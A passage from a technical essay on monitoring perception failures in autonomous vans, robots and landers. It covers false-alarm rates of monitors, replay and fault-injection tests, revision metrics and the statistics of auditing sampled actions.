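A disagreement between sensors also does not show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) connects sensors, software modules and consistency tests in a diagnostic graph. One of its methods finds the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the smallest explanation is a camera fault. A common-cause failure can mislead this method, because it may count one shared fault as two. In a driving simulator, the paper's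 monitors detected some failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, usually with less than five milliseconds of computation.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Other monitors learn to recognise failures from a network's internal signals. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that examines four successive frames to detect when a lidar detector has missed road users in the area just ahead of the car. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one, compared with 81.8% for a version that used single frames.

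About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. An alarm raised the probability of a miss to only about 18% at the 95% setting, and to about 27% at a setting that caught half the misses. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-overhead extra signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own, and these figures support that view.

Robot monitors have lower false-alarm rates, but even those can be too high. *RESCUE* (2026) tests a monitor that responds when a robot has made no progress for some time. With one robot model, the monitor caught 87.9% of failures and gave false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs. Intervening would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%. With another model, the rate was 7.04% and the limit was 0.45%. A monitor that detects most failures can therefore still make the robot less efficient.

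A monitor may also get worse as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold during use. Its false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9% in the main simulated tests, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. In one set of tests, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing runs when it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, but only 29.4% when it did so after every run, probably because failures had begun to count as normal.

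| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict setting | 95% of frames with a miss | 75.9% of other frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, looser setting | 50% of frames with a miss | 23.9% of other frames |
| *RESCUE*, first robot model | 87.9% of failed runs | 7.25% of successful runs |
| *RESCUE*, second robot model | 51.9% of failed runs | 7.04% of successful runs |
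| *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, learning from successes | 94.1% of failed runs | 8.2% of successful runs |

The rows do not show which monitor is best, because a rate per lidar frame can't be compared directly with a rate per robot run. A frame lasts a fraction of a second, and a run lasts much longer. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7% per frame would be unusable in a car.

Combining monitors involves the same tradeoff as voting. *ReAP* (2026) uses one monitor for the current camera view and another for the predicted result of the robot's next movement. Responding to either alarm gave earlier warnings than waiting for both, but also more false alarms. Even when both monitors raised an alarm, the run did not always fail; in one setting, six of 47 such runs succeeded.

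These rates also don't show whether an alarm came in time. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* calls an alarm early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have ended, but the failure may already be unavoidable when the alarm comes. For an irreversible action, engineers should count only alarms that leave enough time to cancel it. They also shouldn't count an alarm as false merely because somebody responded and prevented the failure, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

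### Checking what an action did

An action produces new evidence about the label that led to it. A car pulling away on a level road should accelerate at roughly the commanded rate. If it accelerates more slowly, something may be holding it back, such as a kerb or a person underneath. The Cruise car's traction control responded 3.8 seconds after contact, and software that compared expected with actual movement could have stopped the car then. A kerb can produce the same signal, so the car should respond mildly by stopping, staying put and checking its cameras.

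A lander can make a similar check with an accelerometer. At rest on Mars, the accelerometer would read about 3.7 metres per second squared, because the ground pushes up on the lander. In free fall, it would read close to zero. A reading near zero after an engine shutdown would therefore show that the lander was still falling. Mars Polar Lander would have had about two seconds left before impact, too little time to recover unless its engines could restart almost at once.

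The same idea works before an irreversible action if the system can first make a small, reversible one. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception software should report under each possible fault, then uses control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart. For example, a slight turn moves a real object across the camera image by a predictable amount, while a mark on the lens stays in the same place in the image.

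### Three replay tests

Logs show what a system did with the evidence it received. In replay, engineers run a recorded event through the software several times, changing one part of that evidence each time.

Engineers can cut a recording short by stopping new sensor readings at a chosen frame while the software keeps running. In event A, they might stop the readings 0.1 seconds before the braking order. If the software still orders hard braking, it is acting on an old label with no new support. Cutting hundreds of recordings at different points also shows how quickly the first label becomes reliable. If it is right 70% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 97% after 0.5 seconds, engineers can weigh that gain against the extra 0.3-second delay.

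Delaying the decisive evidence can show whether the system waits for it. In event A, the lidar confirmed the pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the commitment point. Engineers delay that confirmation by 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.4 seconds. With the longest delay, it arrives after the original commitment point, so a van that follows its rule should postpone hard braking and perhaps brake lightly meanwhile. If the van still brakes hard at the original moment, the confirmation did not influence the decision and only happened to arrive before it in the original log.

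Engineers can test for premature actions by inserting a contradiction after the first label and before the commitment point. For example, they can leave the camera images as they are but replace the lidar readings with those of an empty road. They record when the label changes, when the planner receives the change and whether the software cancels the order. They should also run the reverse case, in which the first label is right and the contradiction is a sensor fault, because otherwise software that cancels after every contradiction would get a perfect score. For Mars Polar Lander, engineers could have sent a brief touchdown signal as the legs deployed, followed by readings of no contact, and checked whether the computer still cut the engines.

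Several tools can make these changes. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes settings that delay, repeat or shift individual messages in an autonomous racing car's software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers an open toolkit that inserts faults into chosen frames and can keep clean frames before and after them. *FaultGene* (2026) counts a reading as a lost frame if it arrives too late for the perception software to accept, so a test with delays that long measures the effect of missing evidence rather than late evidence.

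Replay is reliable only up to the first changed action. If the altered test makes a van brake earlier, every later frame in the recording comes from a place the van would not have reached. Testing anything after that action requires a simulator or a real vehicle.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance to camera and lidar data, first in recordings, then on the vehicle's own computers and finally while a Volkswagen Passat drove along a public street. Some disturbances that looked mild in recordings led to lane departures or collisions in live driving, while others that badly affected results in recordings made little difference on the road. Replay is a good way to find faults cheaply, but passing a replay test is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe.

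### Measuring improvement

The logs and replay tests provide three measures:

- Share acted on before verification = actions that began before the system met its requirement / all irreversible actions
- Time to revise = time from the arrival of the first evidence against a wrong label to the withdrawal of that label
- Share called off in time = orders cancelled before the commitment point because of a wrong label / all orders based on wrong labels

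In the vans' log, two of the six actions, C and E, began before verification. Three orders (B, E and G) relied on labels that called for the wrong action, and the software cancelled one of them in time.

Suppose the lidar first showed an empty road 0.15 seconds before the commitment point in event G and 0.1 seconds before it in event E. The software withdrew the label after 0.1 seconds in G but after 0.6 seconds in E. If it had taken only 0.1 seconds in E, it would have withdrawn the label right at the commitment point, and any slower correction would have come too late. In event B, the software never withdrew the label. Leaving B out would give an average of 0.35 seconds and hide the worst case, so a report should state separately how many wrong labels the system never withdrew.

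A company could improve the first measure by making its vans wait longer, but they would then miss more hazards. It should therefore publish missed hazards and late braking alongside these figures.

### What an audit of 300 actions can show

The first measure needs only the system's own log, so a computer can calculate it for every action. Finding wrong labels requires a trustworthy reference, which usually takes a person time to produce, so auditors have to work from a sample.

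Suppose they pick 300 actions at random from 20,000 and find no wrong labels. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

An audit that finds no errors in about 300 actions is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 200 wrong labels in 20,000 actions. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the sample size. To lower it to 0.1%, or 20 wrong labels, auditors would need to check about 3,000 actions and find no errors.

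The bound assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong label. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.25%, or 250 actions. The bound also assumes that the sampled actions are independent, so 300 actions from one junction on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about the rest of the fleet.

The sample has to include uneventful actions, because most actions are uneventful and most errors may be among them. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 actions led to a complaint or a crash, and auditors find wrong labels in 60 of these. They also check 300 of the 19,900 uneventful actions and find six wrong labels, or 2%. At that rate, about 398 uneventful actions would have wrong labels, or 87% of all the wrong labels. With so few errors in the sample, the true number among uneventful actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 860. Even the low figure is more than twice the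 60 found among complaints and crashes.

A sample of actions leaves out cases where the system should have acted but didn't. If a van labels a child as a shadow and drives past, the log contains no braking order to audit. Auditors therefore also need to sample periods when the van didn't brake, relabel the sensor data, and look for hazards that should have made it brake.
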